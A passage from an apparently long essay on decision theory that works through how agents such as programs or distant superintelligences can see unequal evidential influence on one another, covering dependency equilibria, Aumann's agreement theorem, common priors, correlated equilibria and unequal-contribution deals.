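In 2024 Soto put the chance that superintelligences would fail to coordinate because of such disagreements at 20%. This is a personal judgement, and he describes his intuition about how heuristics converge as unjustified. The estimate assumes that coordination is the agents' only objective and leaves out other obstacles, such as commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before others do. He is optimistic partly because he thinks superintelligences trying hard to coordinate could find some way to start even if their heuristics differed. Two simpler programs that play the $1/$3 game once, with little time to study each other, could fail much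 more often.

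## How two agents can share one set of probabilities and still see different influence

From exactly the same probabilities, Alice can put her influence on Bob at 0.59 while Bob puts his influence on Alice at 0.30. They don't disagree, because d(B|A) and d(A|B) are different quantities.

### One covariance and two variances

Let a be the probability that Alice pays in the $1/$3 game, b the probability that Bob pays, and m the probability that both pay. Bob then pays without Alice with probability b − m, so

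d(B|A) = m/a − (b − m)/(1 − a) = (m − ab) / (a(1 − a)).

The numerator is the covariance, as in the formula for the two programs. The denominator is the variance of Alice's choice, if paying counts as 1 and refusing as 0. It is highest, at 0.25, when she is equally likely to pay or refuse, and it falls towards zero as her choice becomes a foregone conclusion. Bob's influence has the same numerator but uses the variance of his own choice:

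d(A|B) = (m − ab) / (b(1 − b)).

The two influences therefore always have the same sign, and unless both are zero, they differ whenever the variances do. Their product is the square of the correlation coefficient, a standard measure that runs from −1 to 1 and is the same in both directions. Alice and Bob can therefore see different influence even though they share one correlation coefficient. Both influences can be above 1/3 only if the coefficient is, but a coefficient above 1/3 doesn't guarantee that both influences will be.

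Suppose Alice's and Bob's programs run the same test, which has a 50% chance of coming out positive. Bob pays whenever it does. Alice pays only if a further check, unrelated to anything in Bob's program, also comes out positive, which has a 30% chance.

| | Bob pays | Bob refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays** | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| **Alice refuses** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| **Total** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

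If Alice pays, the shared test must have been positive, so Bob certainly pays. If she refuses, the test may still have been positive, and Bob pays with probability 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. If Bob pays, there is only a 30% chance that Alice passed her further check and pays too. If he refuses, she certainly refuses.

| | Other pays if you pay | Other pays if you refuse | Influence | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
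|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 1 | 0.41 | 0.59 | $2.00 | $1.24 |
| **Bob** | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | −$0.10 | $0 |

The formulas give the same influences. The covariance is 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075. Dividing it by Alice's variance of 0.1275 gives 0.59, and dividing it by Bob's variance of 0.25 gives 0.30. The correlation coefficient is 0.42. Under EDT, Alice should pay and Bob should refuse, although they agree on every number in the first table.

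### Whether these probabilities survive both agents' reasoning

An obvious objection is that if Alice pays and Bob refuses, they reach the one outcome to which their shared probabilities assign zero probability. If both follow EDT and know that the other does, they can work this out. The table might describe what they expect before they think the game through, but they can't keep believing it afterwards.

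Alice and Bob could revise their shared probabilities. Alice has a reason to pay, so both should consider her more than 15% likely to do so. Suppose they raise this probability while keeping the chances that Bob pays at 1 if she pays and 0.41 if she refuses. Bob's influence then rises too, and once Alice is about 17% likely to pay, it passes 1/3 and he also has a reason to pay. They can continue until both are practically certain that both will pay. Their influences are still unequal, with Alice's at 0.59 and Bob's close to 1, but neither agent now has a reason to refuse.

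They need not revise the table in this way, and other changes to the conditional probabilities could lead them to expect that both will refuse. Answering the objection properly requires knowing which joint distributions are stable when each agent acts on them.

### Dependency equilibria

*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) proposes a condition for this kind of stability. In a Nash equilibrium, the usual concept in game theory, the players choose independently and each player's strategy is best given the others' strategies. In a dependency equilibrium, an agent's expectations about the others may change with her own act. A joint distribution over the agents' acts qualifies if every act with positive probability is best for its agent, given the probabilities of the others' acts conditional on it.

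In symbols, let u(i, k) be Alice's payoff if she does i and Bob does k. For every act i that she might take and every alternative j,

Σ P(k|i) u(i, k) ≥ Σ P(k|j) u(j, k),

where each sum runs over Bob's acts k. The corresponding condition must hold for Bob.

Since conditional probabilities are undefined for an act of probability zero, Spohn considers a sequence of distributions that give every outcome positive probability and converge to the original distribution. He then compares the limits of the conditional expected payoffs.

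To see how mutual cooperation can qualify, suppose that both pay with probability 98.98%, neither pays with probability 1%, and each one-sided outcome has probability 0.01%. If Alice pays, Bob almost certainly pays, and she expects about $2. If she refuses, Bob almost certainly refuses, and she expects about 3 cents. Let the chance that neither pays shrink towards zero, with the chances of the one-sided outcomes shrinking even faster. In the limit, both are certain to pay, and each expects $2 from paying and nothing from refusing.

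The same construction supports many other outcomes. Spohn proves that any definite pair of acts is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. Roughly, each player believes that if she departed from the pair, the other would turn out to be playing the Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual refusal is one too.

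Other dependency equilibria leave the choices uncertain. If Alice might either pay or refuse, both acts must be equally good for her, which requires an influence of 1/3 in the $1/$3 game. The same is true of Bob. The variances of their choices must therefore be equal, so either they are equally likely to pay, or Alice is as likely to pay as Bob is to refuse. Here are three of these equilibria.

| | Both pay | Only Alice pays | Only Bob pays | Neither pays | Expected payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
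|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each 90% likely to pay** | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | $1.80, $1.80 |
| **Each 50% likely to pay** | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | $1.00, $1.00 |
| **Alice 25% likely, Bob 75% likely** | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | $2.00, $0 |

When the agents are equally likely to pay, any shared probability gives an equilibrium, and each agent expects twice that probability in dollars. When their probabilities add up to 100%, Alice's can be anything from 25% to 75%. Neither agent expects more than $2 in any of these equilibria, so none is better for either of them than mutual payment. Spohn finds the same pattern in his own version of the prisoner's dilemma, where the threshold is 1/2.

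This means there are infinitely many dependency equilibria, whereas mutual refusal is the only Nash equilibrium. According to Portakal and Windisch's *Dependency Equilibria* (2024), which shares its title with Spohn's paper, the equations usually define a curve when two players have two options each, and they define two curves in the prisoner's dilemma. Larger games have many more solutions. With ten players and two options each, a typical game has a set of solutions with 1,013 dimensions. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022), one of the first studies of these equations, notes that a typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria.

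*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) narrows the set by using a graph to specify which players' choices may depend on one another. But the graph is an input, like the arrows in functional decision theory, so someone has to decide which players to connect.

In extreme cases, Portakal and Windisch count an outcome in which exactly one prisoner cooperates as an equilibrium, but Spohn's definition excludes it. In the $1/$3 game, Alice loses a dollar if she pays and Bob refuses. Refusing would be equally bad only if the probability that Bob pays, given that she refuses, were −1/3. Portakal and Windisch can allow this because their approximations need not be probability distributions. Spohn's definition better describes what Alice could believe, because probabilities can't be negative.

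Unequal influence can also be stable when the choices are uncertain, if the stakes differ. Suppose Alice can pay $10 to send Bob $10, and Bob can pay $3 to send Alice $17. Alice's threshold is now 10/17, or about 0.59, and Bob's is 3/10. The original table, with its 15% chance that both pay, is a dependency equilibrium in this game because Alice expects $7 whether she pays or refuses, and Bob expects $0 either way. So the objection rules out that table for the $1/$3 game, but not unequal influence in general.

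### What an equilibrium leaves unexplained

Spohn admits that dependency equilibria look like "causal nonsense", as if each player's act caused the other's. He replies that correlated events can have a common cause. A player's act results from her beliefs, desires and intentions, and a common cause may have shaped those of both players. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later manuscript by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, gives the example of the two criminals in the original prisoner's dilemma story. They have committed crimes together for years, so each has had plenty of time to form beliefs that link their choices, and need not give up those beliefs when the police separate them.

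This explanation fits old accomplices better than strangers in a large universe. Another problem is that knowing about a common cause can remove the correlation, as it did for agents who knew what type of pair they were in. Spohn thinks players can either keep the link between their decisions or break it and defect, but his short paper only sketches the theory behind this.

Spohn and colleagues also ask when players would reach an equilibrium. They prove that the players' beliefs form a dependency equilibrium if the players know the game, one another's rationality and one another's linked beliefs, and know that the others know these things. They also describe ways of revising beliefs that may lead to such an equilibrium, although the revisions may never settle.

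Neither result shows that the agents' beliefs about their influence are justified. Both paying would be an equilibrium even for two strangers with nothing in common, if they were certain that they would make the same choice. If they were certain that their choices were unrelated, both refusing would be an equilibrium. The equilibrium condition requires the agents' beliefs to fit the choices that are best given those beliefs, so we can use it to rule out the original table for the $1/$3 game, but not to determine the correct d.

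### Whether Alice can have a credence about her own choice

The variance of Alice's choice depends on the probability that she pays, but it is not obvious whose credence this is. Some philosophers, including Spohn, hold that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that while Alice is deciding, she cannot rationally have a credence about whether she will pay. If this is right, Alice cannot use the whole table to decide.

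One argument for this view is that we can often measure how likely someone thinks an event is by offering her bets on it, but this may fail when the event is her own choice. If Alice bets that she will pay Bob, she can win by paying him, so the odds she accepts may reveal what she would do for the winnings, not what she expected to do. Another argument is that Alice has to treat the choice as open. If she already thinks it 85% likely that she will refuse, she seems to be observing herself instead of making up her mind.

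Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) and replies to many of the arguments for it. According to Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction*, Hájek thinks the thesis conflicts with mainstream commitments in epistemology and decision theory. Isaac Levi defends the thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who doubted that it would matter for game theory in the way its supporters claim, even if it were true.

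One worry about such credences is that Alice might reason, "I will probably refuse, so I should refuse." *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) replies that an act's probability cancels out when one calculates its expected value, under both EDT and causal decision theory. To work out what paying is worth, Alice needs the probability that Bob pays if she pays, not the probability that she pays.

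However, Alice's probability of paying matters to Bob. If it rises from 15% to 20% while the chances that Bob pays given each of her acts stay the same, his influence rises from 0.30 to about 0.38, and he should pay. So Alice can ignore this probability when she decides, but Bob needs it to calculate his influence from the table.

Spohn's interpretation doesn't require Alice to have a credence about her own act. He reads the probabilities in a dependency equilibrium as other people's beliefs about a player, so the 15% is Bob's credence about Alice, and the 50% is Alice's credence about Bob. Alice can still know how likely Bob is to pay given each of her options, and Bob can know the same about her. Their beliefs are compatible if one joint distribution would produce all four conditional probabilities. In the example, the zero in the table makes Alice certain that Bob pays if she pays, and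 Bob certain that Alice refuses if he refuses. Alice and Bob can therefore see different influence without disagreeing, whichever side is right about deliberation.

### Treutlein's model of cooperation in large worlds

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies dependency equilibria to many agents, each in a separate universe. An agent's type consists of her values and her opportunities to promote the values of others. She knows her own type but not anyone else's. The joint distribution over acts then depends on the types of all the agents.

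In one of his examples, each agent has one of two sets of values. An agent who cooperates produces 2 units for each set, while one who acts selfishly produces 3 units for her own set and nothing for the other. Any other agent is equally likely to have either set of values, and agents with the same values always act alike.

Suppose there is only one other agent. By cooperating, Alice gives up 1 unit of her own production. She also loses another half unit on average, because there is a 50% chance that the other agent shares her values and makes the same sacrifice. There is also a 50% chance that the other agent has different values and could produce 2 units for hers, so an influence of d on such an agent is worth d units to her on average. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if d is above 1.5, which is impossible. With ten other agents, the expected loss is 6 units and the expected gain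 is 10d, so d only needs to be above 0.6. If every agent is certain that the others will match her choice, she expects 22 units from cooperating and 18 from acting selfishly, and universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

Treutlein extends Spohn's theorem to this setting. If a plan gives every type of agent at least as much as it would get in some Nash equilibrium, there is a dependency equilibrium in which everyone follows that plan. He concludes that dependency equilibria do little to narrow down what agents should believe about one another, and turns to bargaining theory to choose among the possible agreements.

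Treutlein's model makes two assumptions about shared beliefs. The first is that all agents start with the same prior over types and know that they do. The second is that they all have the same beliefs about what the others will do, conditional on their types. Treutlein calls the second assumption "too restrictive" unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation brings the agents' beliefs together, but he uses it as a starting point.

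Agents who share a prior and agree about everything except their own type can still see different influence. Suppose three quarters of agents have common values, one quarter have rare values, and each agent's values are independent of everyone else's. Suppose also that agents with different values have an influence of 0.8 on each other. For an agent with rare values, a given distant agent has a 75% chance of having common values, so her expected influence on agents with common values is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. For an agent with common values, the expected influence on agents with rare values is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

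The joint distribution over acts is also an assumption of the model. Treutlein describes it as "subjective credences" and attributes the dependence between the agents' choices to their similar decision procedures. He explicitly leaves aside what this dependence consists in and how to tell whether two agents' decisions are dependent. He models partial similarity as uncertainty about whether another agent belongs to a group that uses the same decision procedure, but the probability of membership is also an input. The model can be used to work out what follows if d is 0.6, but it provides no way to check that value.

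Treutlein also doubts that agents can always form their conditional beliefs before they choose. To estimate what Bob would do if she pays, Alice has to work out how a similar program would reason, while Bob's program is trying to work out the same thing about hers. Committing to respond to Bob in a certain way might change what she should expect of him. The conditional beliefs that were supposed to guide her decision may therefore already contain part of it.

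### A circle in which each agent sees one neighbour's choice

Agents who start with the same beliefs can also come to see unequal influence because they observe different things. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol sitting in a circle, facing inwards, with Bob on Alice's left and Carol on her right. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the neighbour on their right, and before deciding, each learns whether that neighbour paid. To start the process, a randomly chosen agent gets a made-up report that the neighbour paid or refused, with equal probability. Everyone knows these rules.

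Suppose each agent initially sees an influence of 0.6 on both neighbours. Alice then receives a report of Carol's choice, which has a one in three chance of being made up. If the report is genuine, Alice's own choice gives her no further evidence about Carol's, so her influence on Carol is zero. If it is made up, she has learned nothing about Carol from it, and her influence stays at 0.6. Her overall influence on Carol therefore drops to roughly 0.2, a third of its initial value. She has learned nothing directly about Bob's choice, so her influence on him may still be near 0.6.

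Bob has a report about Alice, so his influence on her has also dropped to about 0.2. So Alice and Bob see very different influence on each other, as does every other pair of neighbours. In a circle of 100 agents, the chance of getting the made-up report would be only 1%, and each agent's influence on the neighbour to their right would fall almost to zero.

Bob gets a report of Alice's choice and may react to it, so the case is not purely acausal. Finnveden treats it as an exception to his rule that nothing an agent observes may depend on what the others do. The difference in influence doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. Alice can work out that Bob's influence on her should be about 0.2, and Bob can work out that her influence on him should be about 0.6. Each would reach the other's estimates if they had the other's evidence. Only Bob can send Alice money, so her decision whether to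 pay Carol depends on her influence on him, and at these stakes anything above 0.1 is enough to make paying worthwhile.

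## What happens when the agents start from different priors

Suppose Alice estimates her influence on Bob at 0.5 and Bob estimates his influence on her at 0.1. A single table of probabilities could produce both figures only if her choice were much less uncertain than his. But if both also think that each of them is 50% likely to pay, a single table would give them equal influence, so they must be using different tables. Alice's table gives their choices a 75% chance of matching, and Bob's gives them a 55% chance.

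### Different information and different priors

Bob may simply know things that Alice doesn't. Suppose both began by treating every rate at which programs like theirs match, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. Alice has since watched two pairs of programs play, and both pairs matched. Bob has watched 18 pairs, of which 10 matched. With that prior, the probability that the next pair matches, after s matches in n pairs, is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 75% for Alice and 55% for Bob. If they pooled their records, they would have 12 matches in 20 pairs, and both would put the probability at 13/22, or about 59%. Then d would be about 0.18, and both should refuse in the $1/$3 game.

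Now suppose both have watched all 20 pairs and still say 75% and 55%. This could happen if Alice started out as if she had already seen 18 matches and 2 mismatches, and Bob as if he had seen 10 of each. Adding the 20 real pairs gives 30/40 for her and 22/40 for him. Neither has evidence the other lacks, so the disagreement comes from their priors, the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence.

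The common prior assumption holds that all agents' beliefs come from one prior, which each agent has updated on what she has learned. Economists also call this the Harsanyi doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. Under this assumption, agents can disagree only because they have learned different things.

More shared evidence would shrink even the second kind. If both agents saw another 2,000 pairs and 60% of them matched, both estimates would be within half a percentage point of 60%. But two strangers who play once have no such shared record.

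### The agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

The proof uses the set of all situations compatible with what is common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that Alice gives an event a probability of 0.75, these situations fall into groups, one for each thing she might have learned, and the event has probability 0.75 within every group. It therefore has probability 0.75 across the whole set. If it is also common knowledge that Bob gives the event a probability of 0.55, the same argument makes its probability across the set 0.55, which is impossible if he and Alice share a prior.

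This argument also works for each of the two conditional probabilities in d(B|A). If Alice and Bob share a prior, and the value each assigns to each probability is common knowledge, then they assign the same values and so agree on d. But common knowledge of each other's d alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Suppose they are a pair from the pooled population, and Alice knows whether their type is X or Y but Bob doesn't. Alice puts d(B|A) at 0 for either type, and Bob puts it at 0.64. They can share a prior and have common knowledge of both figures and still disagree, because Bob can't infer the type from Alice's figure.

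Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In Aumann's example there are four equally likely situations, and the event occurs in situations 1 and 4. The first person can tell only whether the situation is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. The second can tell only whether it is 4. In situation 1, the first person's probability for the event is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But the second person can't rule out situation 3, where the first wouldn't know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, and they can go on disagreeing.

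If Alice and Bob could talk, they could reach the same estimate without exchanging their full records. When Alice announces 75%, Bob can't tell whether she has seen two matches in two pairs or five in six, so he may move his estimate only part of the way toward hers. He then announces his new estimate, she revises hers, and by Aumann's theorem this continues until the two estimates are equal.

Agents without contact can't do this, so they could still act on 0.5 and 0.1 even if they shared a prior. They also couldn't discover that their priors differ by reasoning through a limited number of levels, such as what Alice thinks Bob thinks she thinks. If their priors agree about which situations are possible, some model with a common prior reproduces their beliefs exactly up to any finite level.

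The theorem also needs more than its usual statement suggests. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions. It must be common knowledge:

- what the common prior is;
- that both people update on their evidence in the standard Bayesian way;
- that they update only on true propositions;
- that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it.

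For each of these assumptions, Lederman constructs cases in which people with the same prior can disagree openly once the assumption is weakened in a natural way. The first assumption is especially demanding for distant agents. Even if all rational agents had the same prior, Alice might not know what it was or whether Bob was rational.

### Correlated equilibrium

Game theorists had already studied players who disagree about probabilities. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies*, calls a random device objective if everyone agrees on its probabilities, as with a coin or a roulette wheel. He also lets players base their choices on subjective devices. Forges and Ray (2024) review that paper and the work that followed in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*. They mention his examples of horse races and elections, where players may disagree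 about who will win and still use the result to decide what to do.

The paper is better known for a second idea, which doesn't require disagreement. In one of its examples, each player has three options, but the solution uses only two, which we can call yielding and pushing.

| | Bob yields | Bob pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields** | Alice $6, Bob $6 | Alice $2, Bob $7 |
| **Alice pushes** | Alice $7, Bob $2 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

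A device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Alice learns only whether it picked A, and Bob learns only whether it picked C. Each pushes if their letter was picked and yields otherwise, so they never both push. Each gets $5 on average, compared with about $4.67 if they randomised independently.

Neither has a reason to depart from this plan. If Alice learns that the device picked A, she knows that Bob will yield, so she gets $7 by pushing and $6 by yielding. If it didn't pick A, she thinks Bob is equally likely to yield or push, so she gets $4 on average by yielding and $3.50 by pushing. The plan is a correlated equilibrium, which means that each player does best by following their own signal if the others follow theirs.

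The correlation in such an equilibrium is different from the one that d measures. Suppose a coin toss tells both players of the $1/$3 game to pay on heads and refuse on tails. If they obeyed, their choices would always match. But when Alice hears "pay", she knows that Bob has heard it too, and she gets $2 by paying and $3 by refusing. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma. In symbols, whenever Alice's signal tells her to do i, every alternative j must satisfy

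Σ P(k|i) u(i, k) ≥ Σ P(k|i) u(j, k).

Spohn's condition for a dependency equilibrium has P(k|j) on the right where Aumann's has P(k|i), so Alice's expectations about Bob change with the act she considers. Under Aumann's condition, she keeps the expectations that came with her signal and asks whether a different act would do better against them. By that test, refusing to pay is always a dollar better, so neither player pays in any correlated equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

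Aumann asks how a player's own choice could help her guess what others will do. He answers that she is "not really conditioning on" her choice, but on the information that led her to it. This is close to the tickle defence, and a defender of EDT can reply, as before, that deciding may give Alice new evidence about Bob.

His main theorem adds the assumption that the players share a prior. If it is also common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given her information, then their choices form a correlated equilibrium. Their private information acts as the correlating device, so they don't need a coin or a mediator. In the $1/$3 game, the theorem implies that both refuse.

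### What remains without a common prior

In a subjective correlated equilibrium, each player evaluates the plan by her own probabilities. Aumann shows that this can produce strange results in a two-player zero-sum game. Each player has one safe option and two risky ones. A player who plays safe wins $2 from an opponent who takes a risk. If both play safe, Alice wins $1 from Bob. If both take risks, Alice wins $9 when they choose the same risky option, and Bob wins $9 when they choose different ones.

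The standard solution is for both to play safe. But suppose they use a horse race to choose between the risky options, and each is two-thirds sure that the result will make them the winner. Then each expects to win $3, more than the $2 from playing safe. Together they expect to gain $6 from a game that can only move money between them. Aumann considers this consistent but not very useful, because it hides the conflict of interest that game theory is meant to study.

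Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) showed in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* that if players have common knowledge of rationality but need not share a prior, they may choose any act that survives repeated deletion of strongly dominated acts. An act is strongly dominated if some alternative, possibly a random mixture of other acts, does better against everything the other players might still do. In the game of yielding and pushing, nothing is deleted, so any combination of choices is possible, including both players pushing. In the $1/$3 game, paying is deleted at the first step.

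This result requires players to choose well even in situations they had considered impossible. Without that requirement, Alice could plan to pay if a particular horse wins, because she is certain that it won't. Bob, who gives the horse an even chance, would then think she is 50% likely to pay. But Alice would not expect to pay, and Bob would still refuse.

So by the usual standard of game theory, disagreement about probabilities doesn't help justify paying. It matters more under EDT, because the two players then compare different values of d with the same threshold.

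### The dispute over common priors

Most economists assume a common prior without arguing for it. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why they accept that people have different utilities but not that they have different probabilities. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, both come from an individual's preferences, and nothing requires two people to have the same probabilities. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, describes a long-standing tension between subjective probability theory, which allows any coherent beliefs, and game theory, in which equilibrium conditions are supposed to determine them.

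Aumann replies that utilities express tastes, and nobody can sensibly ask an expert what their tastes should be, whereas people do ask experts about probabilities and criticise one another for wishful thinking. In his view, two people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He adds that Savage himself liked to point out that reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations.

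Morris's strongest argument against common priors uses the agreement theorem. If people had common priors, they could not publicly disagree about anything, even if they started with different information. But apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time, so a theory that rules this out will leave out important features of the world. Aumann had already considered this objection and thought the evidence inconclusive, because people who respect each other's judgement may still suspect each other of systematic errors, such as ignoring unpleasant information. Another reply, based on Lederman's examples, is that people with the same prior might disagree because they lack common knowledge of what that prior is.

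The economist Faruk Gul raised a different objection in 1998. A prior in Aumann's model may just be a convenient way to represent what the players now believe about the world and each other, rather than a belief they shared at some earlier time. If so, it is unclear why they should have the same prior. Aumann replied that the common-prior assumption expresses the idea that differences in probabilities "should reflect differences in information only".

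One can also state the common prior assumption without mentioning an earlier time. Roughly, the players' current beliefs could have come from a common prior if and only if there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that both sides expect to gain. This answers Gul's worry about what the assumption means, but it doesn't show that rational people must satisfy it. Two strangers in distant parts of a large universe have no shared history to give them the same prior, so any argument that they share one has to rest on what rationality requires.

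An outsider could profit from agents with different priors. Suppose Alice thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true and Bob thinks it is 50% likely. The outsider can buy a ticket from Alice for 15 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, sell an identical ticket to Bob for 45 cents, and keep 30 cents whether or not the claim is true. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) use a principle that rules out such sure profits from a group of players. This principle is a weaker assumption than a common prior, and from it they derive objective correlated equilibrium, the version of Aumann's concept in which the players agree on the probabilities. But Alice and Bob each expect to gain from their own trade, and nobody has yet shown why two strangers should care that together they are certain to lose money.

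### Whether the arguments extend to logical uncertainty

If Alice and Bob have both read both programs, they seem to have exactly the same information. Aumann's argument implies that they should then have the same probabilities. But Aumann assumes agents who know everything that follows from what they know, and such agents would be certain of both programs' outputs. Alice and Bob disagree because neither has finished calculating what the programs output.

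One could count finished calculations as information. If Alice has worked through half of the programs and Bob the other half, they could pool their results just as they could pool their records of matching pairs. But each also has expectations about calculations that neither has done. These expectations come from heuristics and play the same role as a prior. Aumann's argument assumes that only different information could justify different probabilities. That assumption is less convincing here, because any reasoner with limited time needs some heuristics, and two different sets of heuristics can have equally good track records.

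We could instead say that Alice and Bob have the same prior and that at least one of them made a mistake in processing the programs. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos show that errors in processing information and differences in priors are interchangeable in players' decision problems. If that also holds for unfinished calculations, nobody could tell from Bob's refusal whether he has an unusual prior or reasoned badly from a shared one.

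The appeal to expert advice also weakens. An expert who had run both programs could tell Alice what Bob will do, but telling her would remove the correlation. Without running them, the expert would be just another reasoner relying on her own heuristics.

Finnveden considers an agent who has all the information about both algorithms that she will ever get, but who doesn't know how to turn it into conditional probabilities. He suggests treating the conclusion she would reach on reflection as an unknown fact that she can gather evidence about. He warns that her uncertainty may be philosophical, which even logical induction doesn't capture. But if Alice and Bob would reach different conclusions on reflection, they are uncertain about two different facts, and learning either one might not make them agree.

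### When Alice learns that Bob disagrees

In the $1/$3 game, Alice's estimate of 0.5 gives her a reason to pay, but Bob's estimate of 0.1 doesn't give him one, so he refuses if he follows EDT. If Alice knows nothing about his estimate, she pays and loses a dollar.

Now suppose she learns that Bob's estimate is 0.1 and that he follows EDT. She can work out that he will refuse. Her probability that he pays is now 0 whether she pays or refuses, so learning of their disagreement has lowered her own d from 0.5 to 0, and she refuses too. She may still think that Bob has badly underestimated how alike they are, but even if she is right, he will refuse because he acts on his own estimate.

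She doesn't have to be certain. Let w be her probability that Bob has such a low estimate and acts on it, and suppose her own choice tells her nothing about whether he does. In the remaining cases, she still sees an influence of 0.5, so overall

d = 0.5 × (1 − w).

Alice's d falls below 1/3 when w is more than 1/3. For example, if she thinks there is a 40% chance that Bob has reasoned his way to a low figure, her d is 0.3 and she should refuse.

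The collapse doesn't depend on the particular value Alice learns. If she learned that Bob had settled on 0.5, she would infer that he was going to pay, so her d would again be 0 and she would refuse in order to collect $3. Both paying can be a dependency equilibrium if both agents see enough influence, but if Bob's influence stays at 0.1, he refuses even when he is sure that Alice will pay.

Finnveden proves that evidence may raise or lower an agent's influence but leaves it unchanged on average if, by her own probabilities, the evidence doesn't depend on her act. Bob's estimate, together with his rule, reveals his choice, so learning the estimate reduces Alice's influence to zero, whatever its value. That can happen only because, before she learned it, her own choice was evidence about what his estimate would be. Finnveden similarly warns that if Alice uses her actual decision to estimate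 Carol's influence on her, she will always get zero, because the decision is already fixed.

### Betting on the correlation

Agents who disagree can also bet. Finnveden imagines a fact that Alice and Bob can both easily check, such as whether their algorithms are similar. They agree that each has an influence of 0.5 on the other if the fact holds and 0.1 if it doesn't, but Alice thinks it is 10% likely to hold and Bob thinks it is 50% likely. Averaging over the two cases, Alice estimates her influence at 0.14 and Bob estimates his at 0.3, so neither would pay without checking.

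The obvious plan is for both to check and pay only if the fact holds. Alternatively, Alice could pay if it holds and Bob could pay if it doesn't. Finnveden stipulates that Alice following her part of this second plan counts as the counterpart of Bob following his. If we ignore the cost of checking, the plans have these expected gains over refusing:

| | If the fact holds | If it doesn't | Alice's expected gain, by her prior | Bob's expected gain, by his prior |
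|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pay if it holds** | Alice $0.50, Bob $0.50 | $0 each | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| **Alice pays if it holds, Bob if it doesn't** | Alice −$1.00, Bob $1.50 | Alice $0.30, Bob −$1.00 | $0.17 | $0.25 |

Alice prefers the second plan because she pays only in a case she considers unlikely. Bob is indifferent between the two plans. If he thought the fact was 60% likely to hold, he would also prefer the second plan, with an expected gain of $0.50 instead of $0.30.

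This is odd, because Bob sends money exactly when the link between them is weak. The second plan is also worse for the pair whether or not the fact holds. If it holds, they gain $0.50 between them instead of $1.00, and if it doesn't, they lose $0.70 instead of breaking even. The pair's expected total is therefore lower under the second plan at any single probability for the fact, and both can prefer that plan only because they use different probabilities, as with the horse race.

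Finnveden doesn't find this very mysterious, since people can bet on anything, and those with wrong beliefs who like to bet will lose their money. He points out that the bet relies on each agent knowing about the disagreement and still keeping their own view. By Aumann's theorem, agents with a common prior shouldn't disagree in this way, so Finnveden suspects that the bet requires different priors, not just different evidence.

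The bet also needs a fact that both agents can check. If Alice and Bob disagreed only about what Bob would do if Alice took the act she is not going to take, they would have no way to settle the bet.

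## Which agreements hold when the estimates differ

An agent who thinks they have little influence on the other may still have a reason to cooperate if the agreement requires them to give less. The $1/$3 game doesn't allow this, because each player can only pay a dollar or refuse. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden considers games in which at least one agent can choose how much to give.

### Unequal contributions

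In one of his examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. They choose without communicating, and each estimates their influence on the other at 0.5. Suppose the deal is that Alice pays and Bob transfers t dollars.

- Alice gives up $1 and considers it 50 percentage points likelier that she will receive t, so she expects to gain 0.5t − 1.
- Bob gives up t and considers it 50 percentage points likelier that he will receive $5, so he expects to gain 2.5 − t.

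Alice benefits if t is more than $2, and Bob benefits if it is less than $2.50. Finnveden suggests that they would most naturally choose the amount that gives them equal expected gains, which is $2.33. Each then expects to gain about $0.17.

Another possible rule is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard proposal in bargaining theory. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two gains, which here is a transfer of $2.25. Treutlein thinks that agents who can't communicate might converge on this solution because plausible axioms support it. The choice of rule matters little in this example, since Alice should pay whether she expects $2.25 or $2.33.

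In general, suppose Alice gives up c_A to provide Bob with g_B, and Bob gives up c_B to provide Alice with g_A. Both have a reason to go ahead if

d(B|A) × g_A > c_A and d(A|B) × g_B > c_B.

Now let Bob multiply his contribution by any positive number k, which changes his cost and Alice's benefit in proportion. Alice needs k to be more than c_A / (d(B|A) × g_A), and Bob needs it to be less than d(A|B) × g_B / c_B. If both influences are positive, some k satisfies both of them exactly when

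d(B|A) × d(A|B) × (g_A / c_B) × (g_B / c_A) > 1.

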